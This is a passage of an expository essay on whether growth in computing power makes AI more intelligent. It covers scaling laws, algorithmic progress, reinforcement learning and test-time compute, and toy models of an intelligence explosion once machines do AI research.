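Speeding up only the agent comes closest to what the forecasters had in mind. Hutter thought a faster agent should make better decisions because it can reflect longer on what it has seen, but he suspected a limit to how much anyone can do with limited information. For example, a doctor who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for a laboratory to grow a bacterial culture.

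Faster hardware can also run more minds instead of faster ones. A larger society produces more inventions a year, and Hutter noted that an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. But he saw no clear sign that decisions improve as more individuals take part.

Extra computing power improves an agent's decisions only if the agent's algorithm uses it well. Many AI programs produce better answers the longer they run. Given unlimited computing power, some search and planning programs find the best possible answer to simple, well-defined problems. Hutter wrote that in more realistic problems, especially those that involve learning, algorithms usually stop improving before they reach the best answer.

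Chess shows how an algorithm with room to improve can benefit from more computing power. Around 1980 Ken Thompson, who helped build the chess machine Belle, had versions of its program play one another. They differed only in how many moves ahead they searched. Each extra move of search, counting each side's moves separately, added roughly 200 rating points, enough for the deeper version to score about 76 per cent against the shallower one. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, and even a program that skips most of them efficiently needs about six times as much computing power to look one move further. Exponential growth in computing power therefore produced steady growth in skill, without new ideas about chess.

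Hutter noted that human-level AI may still be far away if AI has advanced mainly through better hardware, if speed is separate from intelligence, and if humans are truly intelligent. He acknowledged that these were "a lot of ifs". Experiments can test whether better hardware adds only speed.

### Does software keep up?

Around the turn of the century, many critics thought software was barely improving. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, known for his early work on virtual reality, claimed in *One Half a Manifesto*, published by Edge in September 2000, that software follows "a reverse Moore's Law", becoming slower and more bloated as processors get faster. His laptop at the time took all night to index his files for searching, which a much slower laptop had done in about an hour ten years earlier.

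He blamed disks that had grown faster than the connections to them, and old code that accumulated in large programs until each change caused trouble elsewhere. The work required to solve many problems also grows faster than their size. If a program must compare every file with every other, twice as many files require four times as many comparisons. A computer with twice the storage and twice the speed then takes twice as long to compare all the files on a full disk.

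Lanier saw no evidence that Moore's law could overcome these difficulties "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". Later in the Edge essay, he rejected the idea that a neural network might grow with the hardware until it had an insight and rewrote its own operating system. In every example he knew, things that can change quickly can't change very much. Bacteria, for example, quickly evolve resistance to a drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

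Kurzweil replied in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that software was also improving exponentially, but more slowly than hardware. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while computing power per dollar doubled every year. If both rates held for thirty years, productivity would grow 32-fold and computing power per dollar a billionfold. He also cited speech recognition, where a $5,000 program in 1985 had a 1,000-word vocabulary, needed three hours of training and could not handle continuous speech. By the time he wrote, a $50 program had a 100,000-word vocabulary, needed five minutes of training and could handle continuous speech.

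The speech example doesn't separate better software from faster computers, since the newer program also ran on a much faster machine. Being productive at writing programs is also different from knowing which program would be intelligent. Kurzweil's point about brittleness was stronger. He argued that neural networks and similar methods can produce complex behaviour that their designers did not specify, without becoming as fragile as a large program written by hand.

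Optimisation software allows a cleaner comparison, because researchers can run old and new programs on the same problems. In a later defence of his forecasts, Kurzweil cited the mathematician Martin Grötschel's estimate that one production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003, which is about 43 million times faster. Faster processors contributed a factor of 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of 43,000.

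That example was unusually favourable. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022) compares solvers on many problems and finds that hardware became about 20 times faster. Algorithms became about 9 times faster for linear programming, where all quantities can vary smoothly, and about 50 times faster when some quantities must be whole numbers. These averages leave out much of the gain from algorithms, because new solvers finish in seconds many problems that the old ones could not solve in any reasonable time. Lanier was wrong to suggest that core techniques had generally failed to keep up, but solving well-defined problems faster is still far from general intelligence.

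### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves had a different reason to expect software to lag. In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves (2011) argued that nobody could write the software for a superhuman machine without a deep scientific understanding of how people think, and that this understanding would come slowly. They called the obstacle the "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and their theories become more complicated. Progress is also irregular, because major breakthroughs are unpredictable and sometimes force researchers to rethink what they thought was settled.

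AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* identifies three possible ways to develop the software: understanding the brain, duplicating it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely to succeed by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity. A detailed scan would not be enough to duplicate a brain, for example, because researchers would still need to know how each part behaves.

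In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen and Greaves had cited only his 2001 essay and ignored his 2005 book, which he had written partly to answer critics who thought that software was "stuck in the mud". His main reply on complexity was again that the genome is too small to describe trillions of separately designed connections, so the brain must build most of its structure by repeating simpler patterns, and researchers need to understand only those patterns. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) questioned whether researchers need to understand even the patterns, since people can scan and simulate systems they do not understand.

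Neither side measured the rate of progress in dispute. AI Impacts points out that slow progress and a long way to go don't by themselves show that researchers will miss a particular date. Showing that would require comparable measures of how far researchers have come and how fast they are moving. AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil's book suggests software will develop "fast", but doesn't measure this in years or compare it with hardware.

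The most capable AI systems have since been built from scratch. Their developers trained general-purpose networks on enormous amounts of data, without the understanding of the mind that Allen and Greaves considered necessary. Backpropagation, which Bostrom had thought would not scale beyond a few thousand neurons, now adjusts networks with hundreds of billions of connections. Allen and Greaves may still be right about 2045, since they were writing about machines that surpass all human abilities. But they were wrong to assume that software can't advance far ahead of the science of the mind.

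### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over seventy years of AI research "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In his account, researchers who want results soon build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps at first. But computing power keeps getting cheaper, and over a somewhat longer period than a typical research project, programs that can use more of it overtake those that rely on human knowledge.

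His examples come from several fields. Chess programs beat the world champion through massive search, while many researchers had hoped for programs that understood chess as people do. In Go, programs that combined search with learning from self-play eventually succeeded after decades of hand-written knowledge had failed. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learned their own features replaced programs designed to look for edges and simple shapes.

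Sutton agreed with Allen and Greaves that minds are extremely complicated, but drew the opposite conclusion. Because the contents of a mind have no simple description, he thought researchers should build methods that can discover that complexity, above all search and learning, and stop trying to build the contents in.

Later research offers some support. According to *Bitter lesson*, an encyclopedia article on the essay, researchers who reviewed twenty years of papers from a leading computer-vision conference found "a strong adherence" to the essay's principles. The article also cites reinforcement learning experiments in which general techniques for stabilising a network's training did significantly better than improvements designed specifically for that field. The experiments are the better evidence, because the review mostly shows what researchers chose to work on.

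The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in 2019 that these successes still depended on human ingenuity. Networks for recognising images work well partly because their designers built in the fact that a cat is still a cat when it moves to another part of the picture. People also labelled the training images. Brooks was right, and Sutton's claim is easy to overstate. Sutton compared methods that can use more computing power with methods that can't, and somebody has to invent the methods that can. Forecasters can't use his lesson to tell in advance which methods will keep improving.

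### What scaling laws measure

Researchers have since measured how much one kind of method gains from more computing power. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues trained many transformers, the type of network used in nearly all current language models, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. They scored each model by its loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Better predictions give a lower loss.

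Over many orders of magnitude, the loss *L* fell smoothly with training compute *C*, provided that the size of the network and the amount of data grew in suitable proportions:

*L* = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.05

*C*₀ is a constant fitted to the results. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11 per cent.

| Increase in training compute | Loss, compared with the original |
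|---|---|
| 10× | 89% |
| 100× | 79% |
| 1,000× | 71% |
| 1,000,000× | 50% |

Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. That increase would take between eight and nine years at the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, or forty years if compute doubled every two years.

An 11 per cent cut in loss has a large effect over a long text. Suppose a model starts with a loss of 2, and so typically gives the right token a probability of 13.5 per cent. After the cut, the loss is about 1.78 and the typical probability about 17 per cent. Over a passage of 100 tokens, these small advantages multiply, and the better model assigns the actual passage a probability nearly three billion times higher.

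*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, showed that developers had been using their computing power badly. After training more than 400 models, the team fitted a formula that separates the number of parameters *N* from the number of training tokens *D*:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

No amount of computing power can reduce the error below the constant, 1.69, because nobody can predict perfectly what a person will write next. Epoch AI researchers reanalysed the results in 2024 and put this minimum at about 1.82. The other terms are errors from having too small a network and too little data. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade network size (*N*) against the amount of data (*D*).

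DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.99. The team then used about the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.94. Chinchilla answered 67.5 per cent of the questions correctly on a large set of multiple-choice exams, compared with Gopher's 60 per cent. This illustrates Hutter's condition in a real system, because the developers got a better model from about the same computing power by using it better.

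The data also partly answer Walsh's point about experience. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 80,000 years to get through them. Hardware can therefore replace years of experience with months of training if people have already written that experience down. It helps much less when an agent has to gather experience by acting in a world that moves at its own pace, as in Hutter's case of a fast agent in a slow environment.

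### Why a lower loss is not a skill

Scaling laws predict a model's loss far better than they predict what it will be able to do. In 2020 OpenAI tested a version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters and the full model with 175 billion, both trained on the same amount of text. The full model used about thirteen times as much compute, which by the first formula would lower its loss by about 12 per cent. Yet it got 80 per cent of three-digit additions right, compared with less than 10 per cent for the smaller model.

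Part of a sudden jump in a model's performance can come from how people score the test. Suppose a task has ten steps and the answer counts only if all ten are right. A model with an 80 per cent chance of getting each step right completes the task 11 per cent of the time. Its success rate rises to 60 per cent if the chance per step is 95 per cent, and to 90 per cent if it is 99 per cent. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo showed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many seemingly sudden abilities develop gradually when researchers give credit for partly correct answers.

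This explanation removes some of the mystery, but forecasting remains difficult in practice. An employer needs the whole task done, and to predict when a machine will be able to do it, a forecaster has to know how many steps the task has and how the chance of success at each step depends on the loss. The loss is also an average over all tokens, most of which are easy words, so a small improvement could come from better grammar or from better reasoning.

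Some skills can even get worse as the loss falls. *TruthfulQA* (Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, 2021) tested models on questions that many people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model was truthful on 58 per cent of them, compared with 94 per cent for people, and larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones. A model that predicts human writing well also predicts the mistakes in it. Developers later reduced this problem by training models further on people's judgements of their answers, which requires more than additional computing power.

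### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same result with less computing power. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and other researchers, mostly from Epoch AI, compared more than 200 language model results on standard texts since 2012. They estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of five to fourteen months.

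| Halving time | Gain in efficiency per year | Gain in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8× | about 380× |
| 8 months | 2.8× | about 33,000× |
| 5 months | 5.3× | about 17 million× |

The middle estimate fits the roughly threefold yearly gain that corrected Cotra's forecast. But after ten years, the high and low ends of the range differ by a factor of more than 40,000, so a forecast can depend more on which estimate it uses than on anything about chips. Although algorithms improved rapidly, Ho's team concluded that growing compute had contributed more to the better results.

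In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of these gains. They started from an estimate, based on Ho's study, that training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They then removed important innovations from small models, one at a time, to measure how much each had contributed. Together, these innovations explained a factor of less than 10. Others described in the literature might explain another factor of up to 10, which would still leave most of the estimated gain unexplained.

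The researchers found much of the gain by comparing algorithms at different scales. Transformers replaced an older kind of network called an LSTM, which reads a text one token at a time. The two differed only modestly at small scale, but transformers improved more with each increase in compute. When the researchers extrapolated to the size of modern training runs, the switch to transformers accounted for most of the gain. Including it let them explain a 6,930-fold improvement in total.

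A simple case with invented numbers shows why scale matters so much. Suppose an old and a new algorithm perform equally well at some small amount of compute. From there, the loss falls with an exponent of 0.04 for the old algorithm and 0.05 for the new one. If a developer gives the new algorithm *m* times as much compute, the old one needs *m*^(0.05/0.04), or *m*^1.25, to match it. The new algorithm's advantage is therefore *m*^0.25:

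| Compute, relative to the starting point | Advantage of the new algorithm |
|---|---|
| 1× | none |
| 10,000× | 10× |
| 100 million× | 100× |
| 1 trillion× | 1,000× |

In such a case, how much better the new algorithm is depends on the size of the computer running it. Someone with a small computer would hardly notice the improvement, while a company with a large data centre would consider it revolutionary. No one can fully separate progress in algorithms from progress in hardware, because most of the gain would never have appeared without large computers.

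Gundlach's finding partly reconciles Sutton with Lanier. Transformers were the kind of unforeseen intellectual achievement that Lanier said would be needed, but they were valuable mainly because they could use growing computing power. The extrapolation still needs some caution, because the team could not afford to check it by training old networks at today's largest scale.

### Learning by trial and thinking for longer

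The original scaling laws did not cover the extra computing that recent models do before they answer. They also did not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes successful approaches more likely.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a clear example in January 2025. To make a model called R1-Zero, its researchers trained an existing language model on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. They rewarded correct answers and did not show the model how to reason. During training, its score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. Its answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, because working through a problem at length led to more rewards. When the researchers took the most common of 64 answers to each question, the score reached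 86.7 per cent.

OpenAI had reported a similar pattern in September 2024 for its model o1. Its accuracy on the AIME rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computing power used, both for reinforcement learning and for answering questions. As with Belle, each further step in skill required several times as much computing power.

Extra time at the answering stage helps because it lets a model try a problem more than once. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 1 per cent, a hundred tries give a 63 per cent chance. The dog argument applies when *p* is zero, as it is for a dog playing chess, because no number of tries will then help.

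*Large Language Monkeys* (2024), by Bradley Brown, Jordan Juravsky and colleagues, tested whether repeated attempts help a model fix real faults in software projects. One model fixed 15.9 per cent of them at the first attempt and 56 per cent when given 250 attempts, counting any success. Automatic tests could identify the working repairs. For problems without such tests, the team chose among answers by voting or by asking another model, and these methods stopped improving after a few hundred attempts. More computing power lets a model generate more answers, but a person or program still has to identify the correct one.

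Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), by Yang Yue and colleagues, compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the original models solved more of the problems when given hundreds of attempts. The training had apparently narrowed the range of solutions the models tried. *ProRL* (2025), by a team at Nvidia, found that after much longer training on more varied tasks, a model solved some problems that the original failed however often it tried. The outcome may therefore depend on how long the training lasts and which tasks it covers.

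The largest systematic study of this kind of training found ceilings. For *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics chips. They described the success rate *R* after an amount of training compute *C* with the formula

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ / *C*)^*B*)

*R*₀ is the success rate at the start, *A* is the ceiling, *C*ₘ is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and *B* determines how steeply the rate rises. The success rate follows an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. This differs from the smooth fall in a language model's loss, partly because a success rate can't exceed 100 per cent. Some changes to the training method raised the ceiling, while others only helped the model approach it sooner. A method that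 looked better in a short run could have the lower ceiling.

The software around a model can also affect its performance. GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from the same underlying model, with and without OpenAI's memory tools.

### How much of the progress was hardware?

Since 2020, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, effective compute grew fifteenfold a year. On a logarithmic scale, training compute accounts for roughly 60 per cent of that growth. Using the range that Ho's team gives for gains in algorithmic efficiency, training compute's share is between about half and three quarters.

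Faster chips, improving 1.41-fold a year, account for only about an eighth of the growth in effective compute. A forecaster who had known only how fast chips would improve would have missed most of that growth.

Even these shares are only approximate. If Gundlach's team is right, much of what counts as algorithmic progress would have achieved little without the additional compute, so the two contributions overlap. The calculation also leaves out better training data, the compute used to generate answers, and most recent work on reinforcement learning.

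The fast-thinking dog is a sound objection to the claim that running a finished model on a faster chip makes it more intelligent. Like the dog, the model has the same brain and gives the same answers sooner, unless someone uses the extra speed to let it think for longer or try again. But developers have mostly used their growing computing power to train larger networks on more data, which changes the network itself. GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters, for example, could do sums that the 13-billion version could not. Hutter's worry that AI might have advanced through speed alone doesn't apply to that kind of improvement.

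Whether the next thousandfold increase in compute will help as much depends on the methods developers have by then. Scaling laws justify extrapolating the loss of a particular kind of network somewhat beyond existing measurements. They don't predict which skills will come with a lower loss, or when someone will invent a method with a better exponent or a higher ceiling.

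## What happens to the curve when machines do the research?

The growth curves behind these forecasts measure progress made by human researchers. If machines take over the research, their speed starts to affect how fast they improve. Defenders usually rely on this feedback to support the fourth premise of the argument from Moore's law, which is that further growth in computing power turns a human-level machine into a superintelligent one.

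### Two years, then one, then six months

Ray Solomonoff, an early theorist of machine learning, put the feedback into equations. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined a community of computer scientists that includes both people and machines. Let *c* be the size of the community and *x* the computing power that a dollar buys, both set to 1 at the start, and let *R* be yearly spending on research machines. Then

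d*c*/d*t* = *R* × *x*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A* × *c*

A given budget adds more machine researchers as computing gets cheaper (the first equation), and the growth rate of computing power per dollar is proportional to the number of researchers (the second). Solomonoff chose *A* so that a community of size 1 doubles *x* every four years, his estimate of the trend at the time. A community twice as large doubles it every two years. Because more researchers make computing cheaper and cheaper computing adds researchers, *c* reaches infinity on a finite date.

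The date depends surprisingly little on the budget. If one year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole community (*R* = 1), the curve reaches infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth, a little over 21.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would have cost $100 billion then but $100 million by 2025. If $10 million a year were spent on machines from then on, his equations reached infinity in about 11 years. He didn't take this literally, because infinities in science usually mean that the equations no longer hold. He expected the weak point to be the assumption that computing costs would keep falling, since past declines had depended on radically new technologies. He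 thought it very likely that the computer science community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He was much less sure when the first human-level machine would appear, because it required a general theory of problem solving that might take anywhere from one year to fifty.

Yudkowsky made a simpler version popular in 1996. Computing speed doubles every two years because researchers do two years of work. Suppose that AIs with human abilities take over the job. Their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next two years of work take one calendar year, the following doubling takes six months, and so on:

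2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

After *n* doublings, 4 × (1 − 1/2^*n*) years have passed. A thousandfold increase, or ten doublings, takes just under four years instead of the usual twenty.

The economist Robin Hanson (1996) replied on a mailing list that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky still had to show that power doubles every two years of the researchers' subjective time. In a later message titled *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Hanson (1998) objected that many more people worked on computer hardware than half a century earlier, yet the doubling time had not shortened in proportion. He asked whether anyone had figures.

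Yudkowsky (1998) replied the same day that he had meant the passage to illustrate positive feedback. He said it was not plausible as a forecast, because nothing justified assuming that the doublings would go on forever or that AIs would have exactly human abilities. He expected the real process to be faster, since machines could improve the quality of their thinking as well as its speed.

### Two curves that fit the same past

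Past data don't settle how Moore's law would continue after human-level AI arrives. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky compared two hypotheses. Computing power might grow exponentially with calendar time, or with the time researchers spend thinking and experimenting. People think at a constant speed, so both hypotheses fit the data equally well as long as people do all the research.

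They diverge once the researchers run on the chips they design. Let *y* be the total research time so far, and suppose that computing speed is e^*y*. Research time then passes at the speed of the computers:

d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*, which gives *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*)

This reaches infinity at the date *C*. To keep the old curve, a forecaster has to assume that researchers who think a thousand times faster still need two calendar years for the next doubling, and so need a thousand times as much thinking. That could be true, but the historical curve gives no reason to believe it. Kurzweil's date of 2045 has this weakness, because it comes sixteen years after his date for human-level machines, on a curve he fitted to a century of research by people. Hutter remarked that if Yudkowsky's argument is valid, Moore's law in a sense predicts its own breakdown, through acceleration rather than the slowdown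 people usually expect.

Engineers already use computers to design chips, but Yudkowsky thought this feedback was weak. He guessed that the doubling time would rise from 18 months to perhaps 19 if Intel's engineers had only ten-year-old computers, and fall to perhaps 17 if they had computers from ten years in the future. If the engineers themselves ran on chips six doublings ahead, progress would be 64 times as fast. A ten-year halt in progress would then last about two months.

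Others thought Yudkowsky had underestimated what computers already contribute. Damien Sullivan (1998) had pointed out that chip designers use each chip to help lay out and simulate the next. A commenter on the 2008 essay added that nobody could simulate a modern chip on hardware from 1998. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would connect many old machines together, but conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technology might be harder.

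He called the scenario of researchers running on their own chips "not the tiniest bit realistic", because robots, sensors, factories and customers would have to speed up along with the researchers. The scenario also covers only faster minds and leaves out smarter ones, which he considered the most interesting part of the problem. A chimpanzee, he wrote, can't do in 100 years what a human does in 95. Even if the series of doublings is right, it describes a speed explosion, which isn't enough for superintelligence.

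### When each doubling is harder than the last

The four-year sum assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. A toy model can relax this. Suppose each doubling needs *k* times as much research as the one before, while the machines doing it run twice as fast. Each interval is then *k*/2 times the previous one, and the total is

2 + 2(*k*/2) + 2(*k*/2)² + … = 2/(1 − *k*/2) years, provided *k* is less than 2

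| Work compared with the previous doubling (*k*) | Time for the whole series |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 years |
| 1.14 | 4.7 years |
| 1.5 | 8 years |
| 1.9 | 40 years |
| 2 | infinite: every doubling takes two years |
| 3 | infinite: each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the last |

In this model, when *k* = 2, the growing difficulty exactly cancels the growing speed of the researchers, so Moore's law continues unchanged after machines take over the research. It speeds up at any lower value of *k* and slows down at any higher one.

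Economists later supplied the figures Hanson had asked for. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In the 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues took the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers between 1971 and 2014 and divided it by the average income of graduates to get an effective number of researchers. That number rose 18-fold while chip density kept doubling about every two years.

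Those 43 years contain 21.5 doublings. If *k*^21.5 = 18, then *k* is about 1.14, so each doubling took about 14 per cent more work than the last. The economists' estimates of the total increase ranged from 8-fold to 352-fold, depending on which spending they counted. The highest figure covers only Intel and AMD. Across that range, *k* lies between 1.10 and 1.31, and the series in the toy model takes 4.5 to 5.8 years.

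Hanson was therefore right about the past, and Solomonoff's second equation is wrong for the chip industry. If the growth rate were proportional to the number of researchers, 18 times as many would have cut the doubling time from two years to under six weeks. But the toy model still explodes, because machine researchers would get twice as fast with every doubling, while the work needed for the next one would grow by only 14 per cent. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on the working paper, finds it unsurprising that one more doubling takes a few dozen times as many researchers as it once did, given that chips had by its count become tens of millions of times denser.

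The figure of 1.14 is less certain than it looks. If Sullivan was right that computers do a growing share of chip design, total research effort rose by more than the economists measured, and *k* is higher. But a large team often duplicates work that one fast researcher would do only once, so an 18-fold rise in staff may have produced less than 18 times as much useful research, which would make *k* lower. Research budgets also pay for laboratories and materials, which faster thinking doesn't speed up.

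The later terms of the series have no physical meaning. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the energy efficiency of ordinary silicon can double fewer than eight times beyond Nvidia's H100, and the toy model completes eight doublings in about 4.6 years.

### Waiting for the factory

Some delays don't get shorter when researchers think faster, because engineers still have to build factories, run chips through them and test the results. If each doubling includes a fixed wait of *d* years, infinitely many doublings can't happen in a finite time, so the explosion disappears from the model. Growth instead settles to one doubling every *d* years.

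The table assumes that the wait is part of the original two years, that machines shorten only the rest, and that the work per doubling stays constant (*k* = 1).

| Wait per doubling | Doublings in ten years | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | no limit, within four years | infinite |
| 3 months | 26 | 67 million-fold |
| 6 months | 14 | 16,000-fold |
| 1 year | 8 | 256-fold |
| 2 years | 5 | 32-fold |

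With a two-year wait, even infinitely fast researchers would do no better than Moore's law, but with a three-month wait, growth would be far faster than anything in the history of computing, though still finite. Machines might avoid some of the waiting by designing several generations ahead and building only the last, if simulations could replace what engineers learn from making the chips in between.

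Delays of this kind slowed the chain reaction in the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses the reactor to explain feedback, though it does not claim that minds resemble uranium. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction sustained itself. But about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late, and without them the reaction would have died away. It therefore grew at the pace of the late neutrons, doubling every two minutes. If each neutron had led to 1.0006 new ones without counting the late ones, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The example shows that a reaction can be strong enough to sustain itself and still be slow enough to control.

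### Returns on thinking about thinking

Fermi could calculate in advance when his reactor's chain reaction would sustain itself because he understood neutrons, but Yudkowsky admitted that nobody understands intelligence well enough for a similar calculation. He proposed measuring "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking an AI gets for the effort it puts into getting more hardware, running faster or improving its own algorithms. He wanted each side in the debate to write down the returns it assumed and say which possibilities were already inconsistent with history.

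He described three positions. The first is that returns might be so poor that an exponentially larger investment brings only steady gains. Millions of artificial copies of John von Neumann would then achieve only a little more than one, and most would not be worth building. The second, which he loosely attributed to Hanson, starts from the world economy, where clever people have long reinvested their discoveries and growth has stayed roughly exponential. AIs would gradually do more of this work, and the economy might come to double in somewhere between a month and a year, but no single AI would get far ahead of everyone else.

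Yudkowsky defended the third position, that returns are high. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. People could not use the gains from farming, science and computers to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, but an AI could rewrite its software or get more hardware without waiting for a new factory.

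The evidence from evolution is indirect because natural selection and software engineers search for improvements in very different ways. A better reason to distrust the economic record as a guide is that past gains were not reinvested in improving human brains. This shows that history might not apply, but it is little help in estimating how large an AI's returns would be.

### Chess, learning and harder ideas

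Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued for low returns in a January 2018 post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. Chess ratings had risen in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years, continuing the pattern Thompson found with Belle, and Felten suggested that designing machines might work in the same way. If a machine's rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, a machine a million times as intelligent as some baseline improves only twice as fast as one a thousand times as intelligent, and growth is barely faster than a straight line. Felten said nobody could be sure that machine design has such returns, but he found it very plausible and thought those who predict an explosion had to show otherwise.

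The choice of scale weakens the chess example. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. When ratings rise in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially, and it isn't clear whether skill at research is more like the ratings or the odds. Felten's objection also applies more to smarter machines than to faster ones. A machine that runs twice as fast does the same research in half the time, regardless of how much extra intelligence would help, unless something outside the machine slows it down.

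Walsh objected that being able to do a task is different from being able to improve at it. Early AI research supports him. Solomonoff reported in 1985 that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko did well in several fields but could not find good rules of thumb for improving itself.

The usual reply is that AI research is also a task. People improve AI systems even though they can't improve their own brains, and a machine that did AI research as well as they do would improve AI too. Walsh's distinction still matters for programs that excel at other tasks, such as a superhuman chess program, which contributes nothing to the design of the next one.

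In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argued that good ideas become harder to find (citing the work on Moore's law by Bloom's team), that research runs into bottlenecks, and that exponential growth in hardware has often brought only linear gains in performance. The first argument is weaker than it sounds, because ideas can get harder to find and still allow an explosion if the difficulty grows more slowly than the machines' capacity for research. For chips, each doubling takes 14 per cent more work than the last, far below the 100 per cent that would prevent an explosion. His point about bottlenecks is stronger, because a single step that machines can't speed up prevents an explosion in the toy model, whatever the value of *k*.

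Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that as companies put more AI agents and computing power on a research problem, more of the work will be lost or repeated, so progress will look closer to a straight line than to an exponential. The toy model can include this loss. If doubling the computing power yields only 1.5 times as much useful research, an explosion requires *k* to be below 1.5 instead of 2. Chips would still meet this condition, but the series would take about eight years instead of under five.

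### Software, chip designs and factories

Yudkowsky's series covers only improvements in computer hardware. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, separates three feedback loops. AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or build more chips with the help of robots. The last column gives the paper's estimates of the chance that each loop, once fully automated, would by itself keep progress accelerating.

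| What AI improves | Main delay | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a new model | about 50% |
| Chip technology | many months to adapt factories and produce a stock of chips | about 65% |
| Number of chips | years to build factories | about 80% |

The chance rises to about 75 per cent for the first two loops together and about 90 per cent for all three. These figures leave out obstacles people might create, such as regulation or war.

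They expect companies to automate software research first, because it happens entirely on computers and AI companies can collect their own data on how their staff do it. Chip research depends more on skills that specialists pass on to apprentices, and testing a new idea takes a physical experiment. Automating factories requires advanced robots, which have improved slowly.

In Forethought's analysis, progress accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles the output, which is the toy model's condition in another form. If doubling the effort yields *r* doublings of output, then *k* = 2^(1/*r*), and *k* is below 2 whenever *r* is above 1. Historical data suggest that *r* has been about 5 for computing power per dollar. That makes *k* about 1.15, almost the same as the value from the transistor data. Forethought expects lower returns if AI speeds up only the thinking, and as chips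 approach physical limits.

For software, they cite an estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. This corresponds to *k* of about 1.8, with a range from 1.2 to 5.7, so the evidence doesn't show whether a software loop would accelerate or die away. The software loop has the shortest delays but also the least certain returns. Chip research has better returns, but the machines doing it have to wait for factories.

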